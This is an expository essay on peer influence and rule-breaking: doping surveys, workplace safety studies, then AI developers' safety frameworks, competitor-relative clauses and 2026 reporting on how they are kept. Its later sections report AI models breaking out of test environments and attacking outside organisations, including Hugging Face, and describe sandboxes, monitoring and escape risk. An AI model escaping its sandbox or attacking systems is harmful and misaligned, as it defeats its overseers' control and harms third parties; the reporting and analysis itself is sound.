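We would need to know the true rate to judge whether 19% is an exaggeration. Drug tests cannot measure it, because an athlete who doped in training may be clean by the day of the test. Asking athletes directly is little more reliable when admitting to doping could end their careers.

The randomized-response technique gives athletes some protection when they answer questions about doping. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes the original version, in which participants secretly roll a die to determine whether they respond to "I have used doping substances" or to its opposite. In a later version, some participants get a harmless question instead, depending on their roll.

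Suppose 900 athletes each roll a die. Those who roll one to four say whether they doped in the past year, and those who roll five or six say whether their birthday is in the first half of the year. About 600 athletes answer the doping question and 300 answer the birthday question, and about 150 of those 300 should say yes. If the researcher counts 300 yeses in all, about 150 must come from the doping question, which is 25% of the 600 who answered it. Nobody can tell which athletes admitted doping, because any yes may be an answer to the birthday question.

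The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 900 athletes, the margin of error on that 25% is about ±4.6 percentage points, compared with ±2.8 if everybody had answered the doping question honestly. A researcher would need about 2.7 times as many athletes to get the margin down to ±2.8.

Randomized response seems to draw out admissions. In a German study that Petróczi and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned elite athletes to direct questioning or randomized response. When asked directly, 0.2% admitted doping, compared with 6.8% under randomized response. About 7% admitted using illegal drugs under either method, so the athletes seem to have been hiding doping in particular.

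### Two methods, two answers

In 2011, a working group of the World Anti-Doping Agency tried two methods at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and at the Pan-Arab Games, a multi-sport event in Doha, Qatar. The first used a harmless alternative question, as in the example. In the second, athletes read five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so on average two of the four should be true. An average answer of 2.2 would mean that 20% of the athletes had doped.

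The official drug-test results for the same events come from a review of blood doping, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*:

| Share of athletes | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Doped in the past year, counting method | 21.2% (margin 10–33%) | 10.6% (margin 2–19%) |
| Doped in the past year, harmless-question method | 43.6% (margin 39–48%) | 57.1% (margin 52–62%) |

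At the World Championships the same athletes completed both surveys, in random order, so differences between the people surveyed cannot explain why one method's estimate was twice the other's. At the Pan-Arab Games, where each athlete was randomly assigned one of the surveys, the ratio between the estimates was more than five to one.

The higher figures became public first, and people often cite them as evidence that about half of elite athletes dope. Petróczi and colleagues, who published the counting results in 2022, warn against assuming that the higher number is closer to the truth. They estimate that about 32% of athletes at the World Championships did not follow the instructions for the counting survey. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* reports that such lapses are common, at nearly 29% on average, and that researchers seldom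 measure them.

Careless answers can distort the estimate badly. For example, if only 10% of the 900 athletes dope but 300 ignore the die and answer yes or no at random, those 300 give about 150 yeses. Of the other 600, about 400 answer the doping question, with 40 yeses, and 200 answer the birthday question, with 100 yeses. The researcher counts 290 yeses, subtracts the 150 expected from the birthday question, divides by 600 and gets 23%. If the careless 300 had all said no to be safe, the estimate would have been slightly below zero.

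In this design, random answers pull the estimate toward 50% whatever the true rate. This may help explain why the two methods in the British study gave similar estimates for supplements that boost hormones (59.4% and 62.6%) but very different ones for doping (55.4% with the harmless question and 12.8% with the counting method). Random answers would shift the estimate much more if the true rate were 13% than if it were 60%. But random answers alone could not push an estimate past 50%, so something else must have contributed to the 55.4%.

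The lower figures may also be wrong, because a doper can hide in the counting survey just by reporting one statement fewer. In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) defend the original results, which Ulrich's team had published. They restate the results as doping rates of at least 30% at the World Championships and at least 45% at the Pan-Arab Games, and argue that the counting data also fit high rates of doping.

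Other estimates are mostly lower. Gleaves, Petróczi and colleagues, in *Doping prevalence in competitive sport*, reviewed 105 studies with rates from 0% to 73%, most of them under 5%. That review mixes direct questions, randomized questions and drug tests. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled only surveys that used randomized response or similar methods, 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. Among competitive athletes, they estimate that 22.6% had ever doped in surveys covering several sports and 12.7% in surveys of a single sport. These estimates rest partly on a guess, because some surveys can only identify a group of people who disobeyed the instructions, and Sagoe and colleagues assumed that half of them had doped.

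The Australians' 19% is therefore close to what the better surveys suggest, although "ever doped" covers more athletes than current doping does. An anti-doping agency that told athletes, based on its test results, that only 2% of them dope would probably be wrong. Until the true rate is clearer, nobody can be sure which athletes' beliefs need correcting.

### Why dopers give higher estimates

The gap between users' and non-users' estimates does not depend on the true rate. In *Self-admitted behavior and perceived use of performance-enhancing vs psychoactive drugs* (2011), a survey of 82 Hungarian athletes, the 14.6% who admitted doping estimated its prevalence at 34.6% on average, while the rest estimated it at 16.9%. The gap was almost the same in the British pilot survey by Petróczi and colleagues.

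A gap of this size could arise even if athletes did not influence each other. Suppose athletes estimate how common doping is from five people, including themselves. If the same number of the other four dope, a user's estimate will be 20 percentage points higher than a non-user's because the user also counts themselves.

A study of amphetamine use among students, also cited by Petróczi and colleagues, closely fits this arithmetic. About 35% of the students reported using amphetamines. If the other four people in the sum match that average, users should guess (1 + 4 × 0.35)/5 = 48%, and non-users (4 × 0.35)/5 = 28%. Users actually guessed 48% and non-users 29%. The match partly results from picking the right number of people, and students probably did not do the sum. But people can produce the whole pattern just by treating themselves as a small sample of everyone else.

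Sorting may also contribute, if users tend to have friends who use. General cynicism about rules is a less likely explanation, because the Hungarian dopers gave higher estimates for doping but not for recreational drugs, and the students who took amphetamines overestimated amphetamine use but not other behavior.

Petróczi and colleagues wanted to use the gap to detect dopers. In their pilot, athletes who guessed that more than 20% of others doped had about six times the odds of being users themselves. The uncertainty range was 1.4 to 31 times, because only nine people counted as users. The comparison also left out 39 of the 124 athletes, most of whom denied doping but said they would dope in at least one hypothetical situation. When athletes estimated how many others would dope in such situations, the gap shrank from about 20 percentage points to 8 and was no longer statistically significant.

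Athletes' guesses about other people's conduct may partly reveal their own. Petróczi and colleagues saw a use for the guesses for this reason, while Gleaves and colleagues left them out of their review because they would be a poor measure of everyone else's conduct.

The gap also fits the doping game. In one version of the earlier example, an athlete with a sense of fair play dopes if they think the chance that a rival dopes is above 29%. The Hungarian users' average estimate is above that threshold and the non-users' is below it. But projection would produce the same pattern. The survey answers don't help distinguish the two explanations, because the questions typically cover athletes in general or in the respondent's sport, which includes both training partners and opponents.

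### Asking about beliefs first

None of these doping surveys measured beliefs first and doping later. Petróczi and colleagues call for studies that follow athletes over time and cite earlier work on whether schoolchildren who overestimate their classmates' drinking and marijuana use are more likely to start.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose researchers followed 1,000 clean athletes for a year, half of whom thought doping was common. If 4% of that half and 2% of the others started to dope, the groups would have 20 and 10 new dopers. Even this doubling of the risk would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance. Using randomized response would make the study harder, because researchers could not tell which athletes were clean at the start.

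Students who use generative AI against course rules would be easier to follow over time than athletes who dope, because a term is short and the behavior is probably much more common. A single survey would still be open to projection, in which students who use AI assume that their classmates do too. Rules also differ between teachers, so a student who says that 60% of classmates use a tool may be counting many who break no rule. Researchers would need to ask about one course with one clear rule, and to ask students at the start of term what they expect their classmates to do. They should also record whether the course grades students against one another, since that makes classmates rivals as well as peers.

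### Shortcuts on building sites

Workers can see what their colleagues do, so their beliefs should be more informative than athletes' guesses. Liang, Lin and colleagues surveyed 345 construction workers on four high-rise projects in three Chinese cities for *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* (2018). They distinguished routine violations, where a worker cuts corners to save time or effort, from situational ones, where conditions make the rule hard to follow, such as when protective equipment is not at hand.

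Routine and situational violations were both strongly related to what workers said about their coworkers, with coefficients of 0.63 and 0.51 respectively. The first means that a worker whose view of coworkers' routine violations is one standard deviation worse than average tends to report 0.63 standard deviations more routine violations of their own.

The questions make projection hard to rule out. Workers first rated statements such as "My coworkers sometimes cut corners if it makes the task easier." Later in the questionnaire they rated the same statements with "I" in place of "My coworkers". Workers who want to seem consistent, or who tend to agree with any statement, would produce a correlation even if they had never observed their coworkers' behavior.

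Shared conditions could also explain the link, but the results don't fit the simplest version of that explanation. If a site has too few harnesses, everybody will sometimes work without one, so situational violations should be especially alike within a crew. Yet the link was stronger for routine violations. People may copy habits more readily than responses to a shortage, as Liang and colleagues conclude. Or they may be quicker to project their habits onto coworkers, since someone who cuts corners for convenience has more need of an excuse.

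Workers who saw more violations also felt under more pressure to produce. Liang and colleagues read this as coworkers' shortcuts creating the pressure, though a late project could instead put pressure on everyone and make them all cut corners. Their reading is plausible on a building site, where one crew's delay holds up the next. They point out that colleagues may see a worker who insists on following the rules as uncooperative. Besides influencing opinions, a shortcut there sets a pace that careful workers have to match.

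### Management's influence through coworkers

Schwatka and Rosecrance (2016), in *Safety climate and safety behaviors in the construction industry*, asked whether managers or coworkers matter more to workers' safety behavior. They surveyed 300 unionized construction workers at three firms in the US Pacific Northwest. Workers rated how committed top management, their supervisor and their coworkers were to safety, and reported how often they followed safety rules and took part in safety activities.

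Coworkers' commitment had a coefficient of 0.63 for following rules and 0.59 for taking part. Neither management nor supervisors had a direct link to workers' conduct once coworkers were in the model. Management's influence seemed to pass entirely through the crew, along two routes:

- from top management to coworkers to conduct: 0.35 × 0.63 = 0.22
- from top management to supervisors to coworkers to conduct: 0.66 × 0.33 × 0.63 = 0.14

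Together these give management an indirect coefficient of 0.36 for following rules and 0.34 for taking part. On this account, a manager who cares about safety but cannot win over the crew will not improve either.

That conclusion is stronger than the survey can support. One item in the coworker scale reads "My coworkers and I take responsibility for each others' safety", so workers were partly describing themselves. A scale that includes the respondent will predict the respondent's conduct better than a scale about distant executives, which can make the executives look irrelevant. Schwatka and Rosecrance acknowledge that behaving safely could instead lead workers to see their coworkers as more committed. They also suggest that union members may feel unusually responsible for one another, which would make the result less applicable to other workers.

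Management has a larger role in other surveys. In *Multilevel Safety Climate and Safety Performance in the Construction Industry*, only part of management's effect came through coworkers. Schwatka and Rosecrance themselves cite a study of Italian manufacturing and a comparison of four samples of workers from several countries, both of which found a direct link between top management and workers' conduct.

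### The same workers a year later

Fugas, Meliá and Silva (2011), in *The "is" and the "ought"*, surveyed the same people twice, which the doping surveys had not done. They gave questionnaires to workers at a passenger transport company in 2007 and again about a year later. The workers made up their own codes, which let the researchers match their answers without names. Only about half of the first group could be matched, which left 132 men.

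The questionnaire separated four beliefs that other surveys often merge. Workers rated how safely their supervisors and coworkers behaved, and what supervisors and coworkers thought people should do. They also reported two kinds of conduct of their own. One was following the rules, such as using protective equipment. The other was proactive safety, such as suggesting improvements, which no rule required. Fugas (2010), in *Percepções sobre as Normas Emergentes e Comportamentos de Segurança*, the doctoral thesis that contains the study, gives the coefficients:

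| Belief in the first year | Proactive safety a year later | Following rules a year later |
|---|---|---|
| What supervisors do | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| What supervisors think people should do | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| What coworkers do | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| What coworkers think people should do | −0.05 | 0.17 |

Workers who thought their coworkers took safety seriously were more proactive a year later, with a coefficient of 0.38. This was the only statistically significant association with workers' beliefs about other people. None of those beliefs predicted whether workers followed the rules, but safety training did, with a coefficient of 0.18.

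These coefficients don't take account of how workers behaved in the first year. Someone who was already proactive in 2007 might have projected this onto coworkers at the time and simply carried on. The thesis also prints the correlations between all the answers, which makes it possible to check both directions. Proactive safety in the second year had a correlation of 0.35 with coworkers' conduct in the first and 0.39 with the worker's own proactive safety in the first. Those two first-year answers had a correlation of 0.51 with each other. The part of the link with coworkers that remains after allowing for the worker's own starting point is

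(0.35 − 0.39 × 0.51)/(1 − 0.51²) ≈ 0.20.

The same sum can be done for rule-following, and for the reverse direction, in which a worker's own conduct shapes their later view of coworkers, as projection would have it:

| Link from the first year to the second | Correlation | Allowing for the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| *Proactive safety* | | |
| Coworkers' conduct to own conduct | 0.35 | 0.20 |
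| Own conduct to view of coworkers | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| *Following rules* | | |
| Coworkers' conduct to own conduct | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Own conduct to view of coworkers | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Each figure in the last column has a margin of error of nearly ±0.2, so only the 0.20 is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. The pattern for proactive safety favors real influence from coworkers. For rule-following, it leans toward projection, but the evidence is weak.

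In the second questionnaire alone, workers' rule-following had a correlation of 0.45 with their coworkers' conduct, not far below the figures from the building sites. When the two were measured a year apart, the correlation was 0.08. Treating the 0.63 from China as the strength of a peer effect would give a social multiplier of about 2.7, but most of that could be an artifact of asking both questions on the same day.

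### Why rule-following might not spread

Fugas suggests that informal influence on rule-following was limited because the company was bureaucratic and checked compliance closely, so workers did not need to look at each other to learn what was acceptable. But nobody had told them how proactive to be, so they took their cue from colleagues. Coworkers' conduct also had more effect in teams that agreed about what their supervisor wanted, though this accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Similarly, an earlier study by Neal and Griffin, which Fugas cites, followed workers over time and found that a company's safety climate predicted later participation in safety activities but not later compliance.

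Supervisors may still matter for compliance. In *Another look on safety climate and safety behavior*, a survey of 356 transport workers by the same three researchers, rule-following was associated with what supervisors approved of, and proactive safety behavior with what coworkers did. But this was a single survey, and in the study of 132 workers, supervisors' approval had no detectable effect a year later.

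The year between questionnaires may also have been too long. Vehicle inspectors who changed stations adjusted their pass rates within a month. If bus or train workers pick up a colleague's shortcut that quickly, and drop it when the colleague moves to another shift, a belief recorded a year earlier would do little to predict their behavior. Workers' views of their coworkers changed a good deal over the year, with a correlation of only 0.42 between the two questionnaires. Questionnaires a few weeks apart would be a better test.

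Compliance was self-reported, but teams whose members said they followed the rules had fewer accidents in the company's records (a correlation of −0.75) and lost fewer working days to them. The study also tried to correct for people who rate everything favorably by including an unrelated statement about whether the company's priorities were clear. Neither the accident records nor this correction accounts for workers who dropped out, changed jobs or got hurt between the two rounds.

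The surveys give some evidence that extra effort spreads among coworkers, but little evidence that breaches of a clear and closely enforced rule do. This is compatible with the finding that new colleagues made financial advisers more likely to break rules, because advisers work largely unobserved and nobody checks each transaction the way a transport company checks its equipment.

### Coworkers and competitors

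None of these workplace surveys asked about other companies, and their results would not carry over easily, because people know much less about competitors than about colleagues. Someone who estimates how common a breach is from twenty colleagues and themselves gives their own conduct a weight of one in twenty-one, so the estimates of people who break the rule and people who don't would differ by about five percentage points. With only one other person to go on, the gap would be 50 points. Beliefs about rivals, whose conduct people rarely see, should therefore contain much more projection of people's own conduct than beliefs about colleagues. A strong link between beliefs about rivals and a person's own breaches would be correspondingly weak evidence of influence.

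People also have reasons to care about a coworker's conduct that don't apply to a competitor's. A coworker can carelessly drop a tool on them or warn them about a loose board. Competitors' accidents don't harm them, though competitors' shortcuts may lose them a contract. Coworkers can also reward or punish each other directly, for example by treating a careful worker as a nuisance, which another company's staff can't do.

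Of the groups surveyed, athletes are the closest to being rivals, but they were mostly asked about doping in general. An athlete might think that training partners are clean and opponents are not, and the doping game would predict a response only to the belief about opponents. Researchers could test which group matters by asking athletes about each separately and surveying the same athletes again a season later.

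## Safety rules at AI developers and reports on how they are kept

Employees of AI developers can see whether their colleagues follow a safety rule, but they mostly learn about rivals from announcements and news reports. Whether colleagues or rivals influence them depends partly on what the rules require and who can waive them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published a good deal about their rules.

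### What the companies require

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI added a document on how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. In that document, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach.

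OpenAI and Anthropic both test models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's staff assess whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level, and a higher rating calls for stronger safeguards. In September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report.

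Security rules mainly protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described the controls it was planning for a level of protection called ASL-3, which it put into effect in May 2025. Employees who needed the weights would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and would then get temporary access with as few permissions as possible. A second person would have to review any change to important code, and computers would run only approved software.

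Companies also monitor how staff use unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review before internal use, automated monitoring of that use, and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside. OpenAI outlined similar measures in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring staff to document a training run's safety before continuing it. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this into a rule.

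Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update its board every quarter. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI recently updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps, and thinks this could put pressure on other companies to follow.

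Some of these rules are much clearer than others. A rule that a second person must approve access to the weights leaves little room for interpretation. But Anthropic has stopped listing the controls it will need for future, more capable models, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about a model's risks. The standard of "a strong argument" is much more ambiguous than the yellow light in the traffic-light experiments, where people obeyed less when that light made the rule ambiguous.

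### What one person can break

Neither company sorts its rules by who could break them, but the published descriptions suggest a rough division:

| Rule | How one employee could break it | What takes a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Run a weak test, or leave its flaws out of the write-up | Cut the time for testing, or release the model anyway |
| Restrict access to model weights | Approve a colleague's request without reading it | Decide who needs access |
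| Keep models in sandboxes and monitor them | Give a model more access than its task needs | Leave monitoring off for a whole test or training run |
| Report breaches | Keep quiet | Ignore a report |

Software enforces some of the rules in the first column, so employees cannot simply forget them the way a forklift driver can forget a seat belt. Employees often still decide how carefully to check a colleague's work. If an engineer asks for access without a good reason and a colleague approves it anyway, both have broken the rule and both know it. Such breaches may spread more than those that people commit alone, as with cheating at the military academies.

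Management also decides which employees the rules should guard against. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that those few did not change the level of risk much. For more capable models, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying conduct by people and AI systems, which should make breaches more likely to be detected.

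### Clauses about rivals

Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Williams and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank. They quote these provisions:

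| Developer | Provision as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
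| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to tools already available, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | Counts only help beyond what public research or existing tools provide |

Only the provisions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover changing a safeguard. The other three companies take rivals into account earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need one. Anthropic has since replaced its provision.

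OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and say publicly that it is making the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to back that up. Any use of the clause should therefore leave a public record, unlike an employee's private shortcut. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework, so the wording may change.

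The clauses appear to have spread from company to company, though the dates alone do not establish copying. Anthropic had a narrow version for extreme emergencies in 2023 and broadened it in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The four companies that published in the same month could have been responding to the same deadline or market.

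### The case for relaxing, and GovAI's objections

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses with much the same argument. If another company already offers, without safeguards, a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, would-be attackers will use that model instead, so a company's own safeguards prevent little harm and still cost money. Williams and colleagues accept that this seems reasonable at first sight, but add that companies may also fear a competitive disadvantage, although no company gives this reason in its framework.

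That disadvantage can be large. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If the figure applied to all of a company's work, the company would need 120 computers to do what a rival without monitoring does with 100.

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably. Anthropic could not say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 protections when it released the model. Companies know less about their rivals' models than about their own, and they keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may also find it easy to believe that its rivals are careless.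 If it cuts corners itself, projection could also lead it to assume that they do the same.

Even if a company has accurate information about a rival's unguarded model, dropping its own safeguards could increase the total risk. The risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model and could easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon and only 30 have heard of the rival's model. If a better-known company drops its safeguards, the number who can get help could rise from 30 to 100. Attackers would also have to gain nothing from using the two models together, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely.

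Other risks, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. If a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000, it harms 100 people. A company with 50 million users and a harm rate ten times lower harms 50. If that company relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, it harms 500, and the total rises from 150 to 600. The risk of losing control grows with the number of models. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

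Williams and colleagues also describe two ways standards could fall across the industry. Other companies could relax their safeguards to keep up with one careless company, until all had standards as low as that company's. Or each company could make a change that adds only a little risk, with nobody tracking the total. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5%, it would be about a third higher.

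OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage only if it estimates the rival's safeguards correctly. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 10 on some scale. Each underestimates the other by two points and keeps its own safeguards one point above its estimate. The first company thinks the second is at 8 and drops to 9. The second then thinks the first is at 7 and drops to 8, and the first responds by dropping to 7. Both companies' safeguards fall even though each intends to be the more careful one. The duty to share information is meant to catch such mistakes, and the clause would be dangerous without it.

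Developers may also face legal liability. Williams and colleagues compare them to a series of asbestos mines that each exposed the same worker, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would still hold all of them liable. A developer that adopted a safeguard and later removed it would also find it hard to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

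### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Anthropic says the old policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The company now separates the measures it expects to take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

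Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The careful developer would be like the clean athlete in the doping game. But Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its rules because of what it expects rivals to do.

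Its new commitments about competitors mostly concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
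| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A rival is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

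Anthropic has in effect made itself a conditional rule-follower, which will hold back if its rivals are far behind or are also careful. Under the old clause, it could lower its safeguards only if it believed a rival was careless, so uncertainty kept them in place. Now it has a duty to delay only when it has good evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack.

The revision does make it harder for executives to use rivals as an excuse in private. If a Risk Report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must approve it. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company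 has done to encourage regulation.

Critics complained that Anthropic had turned an unconditional promise into a conditional one. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that all the companies "succumb to the incentives". He called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But the version in force until February already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, so the old promise was weaker than both Anthropic and its critics describe it.

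GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a more mixed verdict. It considers honesty about constraints better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

A dispute from the same weeks shows why companies expect to lose business if they show restraint. Axios reported that Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI, which says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Restraint can also attract customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

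Anthropic has since been more cautious than its written commitments require. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds.

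The grades are based largely on public policies, research, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies completed, so they measure what companies promise and disclose better than they measure what staff do. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare the old commitments with the new ones.

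### What insiders and outsiders reported in 2026

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, OpenAI had changed who does its safety work, but that alone would not show that anybody had broken a rule.

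The best-documented case of pressure comes from September. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), whose reporters saw messages. The employees said the company introduced no new security measures, according to Business Standard's reprint of the story. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

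Here, managers overrode a concern that employees had raised. The employees did what a reporting rule would require, and the story does not show that the executives broke a written rule by going ahead. The executives cited a release date, which a rival's plans may have influenced, but so may customers or investors. In a summary printed with the story, OpenAI replies that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

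At a briefing in Washington on September 29, the GovAI researcher Alan Chan said that models inside AI developers had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026) reported the remarks in October, in *'We can't trust them completely'*, and noted that Chan did not point to a specific case. Chan does not work for a developer, but OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder are among the co-authors of a recent paper he led.

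OpenAI had already said that it intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said in July that its models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Testers can have a good reason to leave safeguards off, because they cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. A team or its managers usually make this decision, and it breaks a rule only if the company's rules required safeguards in tests. Neither company's statement suggests that an individual employee switched safeguards off against instructions.

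In early October David Robinson explained in an essay in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he objected to the company's habit of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wrote that it was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

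In Reuters' report, Robinson criticizes the company's general approach but does not describe a colleague breaking a rule or a manager rejecting a particular warning. His account carries weight because he knew the framework from the inside. It suggests that a company can follow its written rules and still move faster than some of the people who wrote them think is safe.

The November report, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), has the most sources. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

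An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That point also applies to the pause on general release that Anthropic announced six days later.

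Mills describes fears about what executives may do, and the report doesn't show that any breach or override has happened. If anything, it suggests that many staff disapprove of taking risks, which would make careless colleagues less persuasive. But people who talk to reporters about safety probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, and "many employees" could be a small share of a large company.

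As reported, none of these people gave a rival's lax safety practices as the reason for a decision. They blamed speed, release dates and profit, though competition could be behind all three. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. The accounts concern decisions by managers and companies much more than breaches by individuals, as one would expect if pressure from rivals reaches workers mainly through their employer. However, journalists are more likely to hear about a rejected warning than about an engineer who approved a colleague's code without reading it.

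### How often staff follow the rules

None of these policies, grades or news reports measures how often staff follow internal safety rules or what staff believe about compliance at rival companies.

The closest thing to a report on how staff keep these rules is a review that Anthropic published in October 2024, after the first year of its safety policy. It found four shortfalls. Staff finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. They replaced some tests named in the policy without updating the policy, though one reading of the text required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have underestimated it. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

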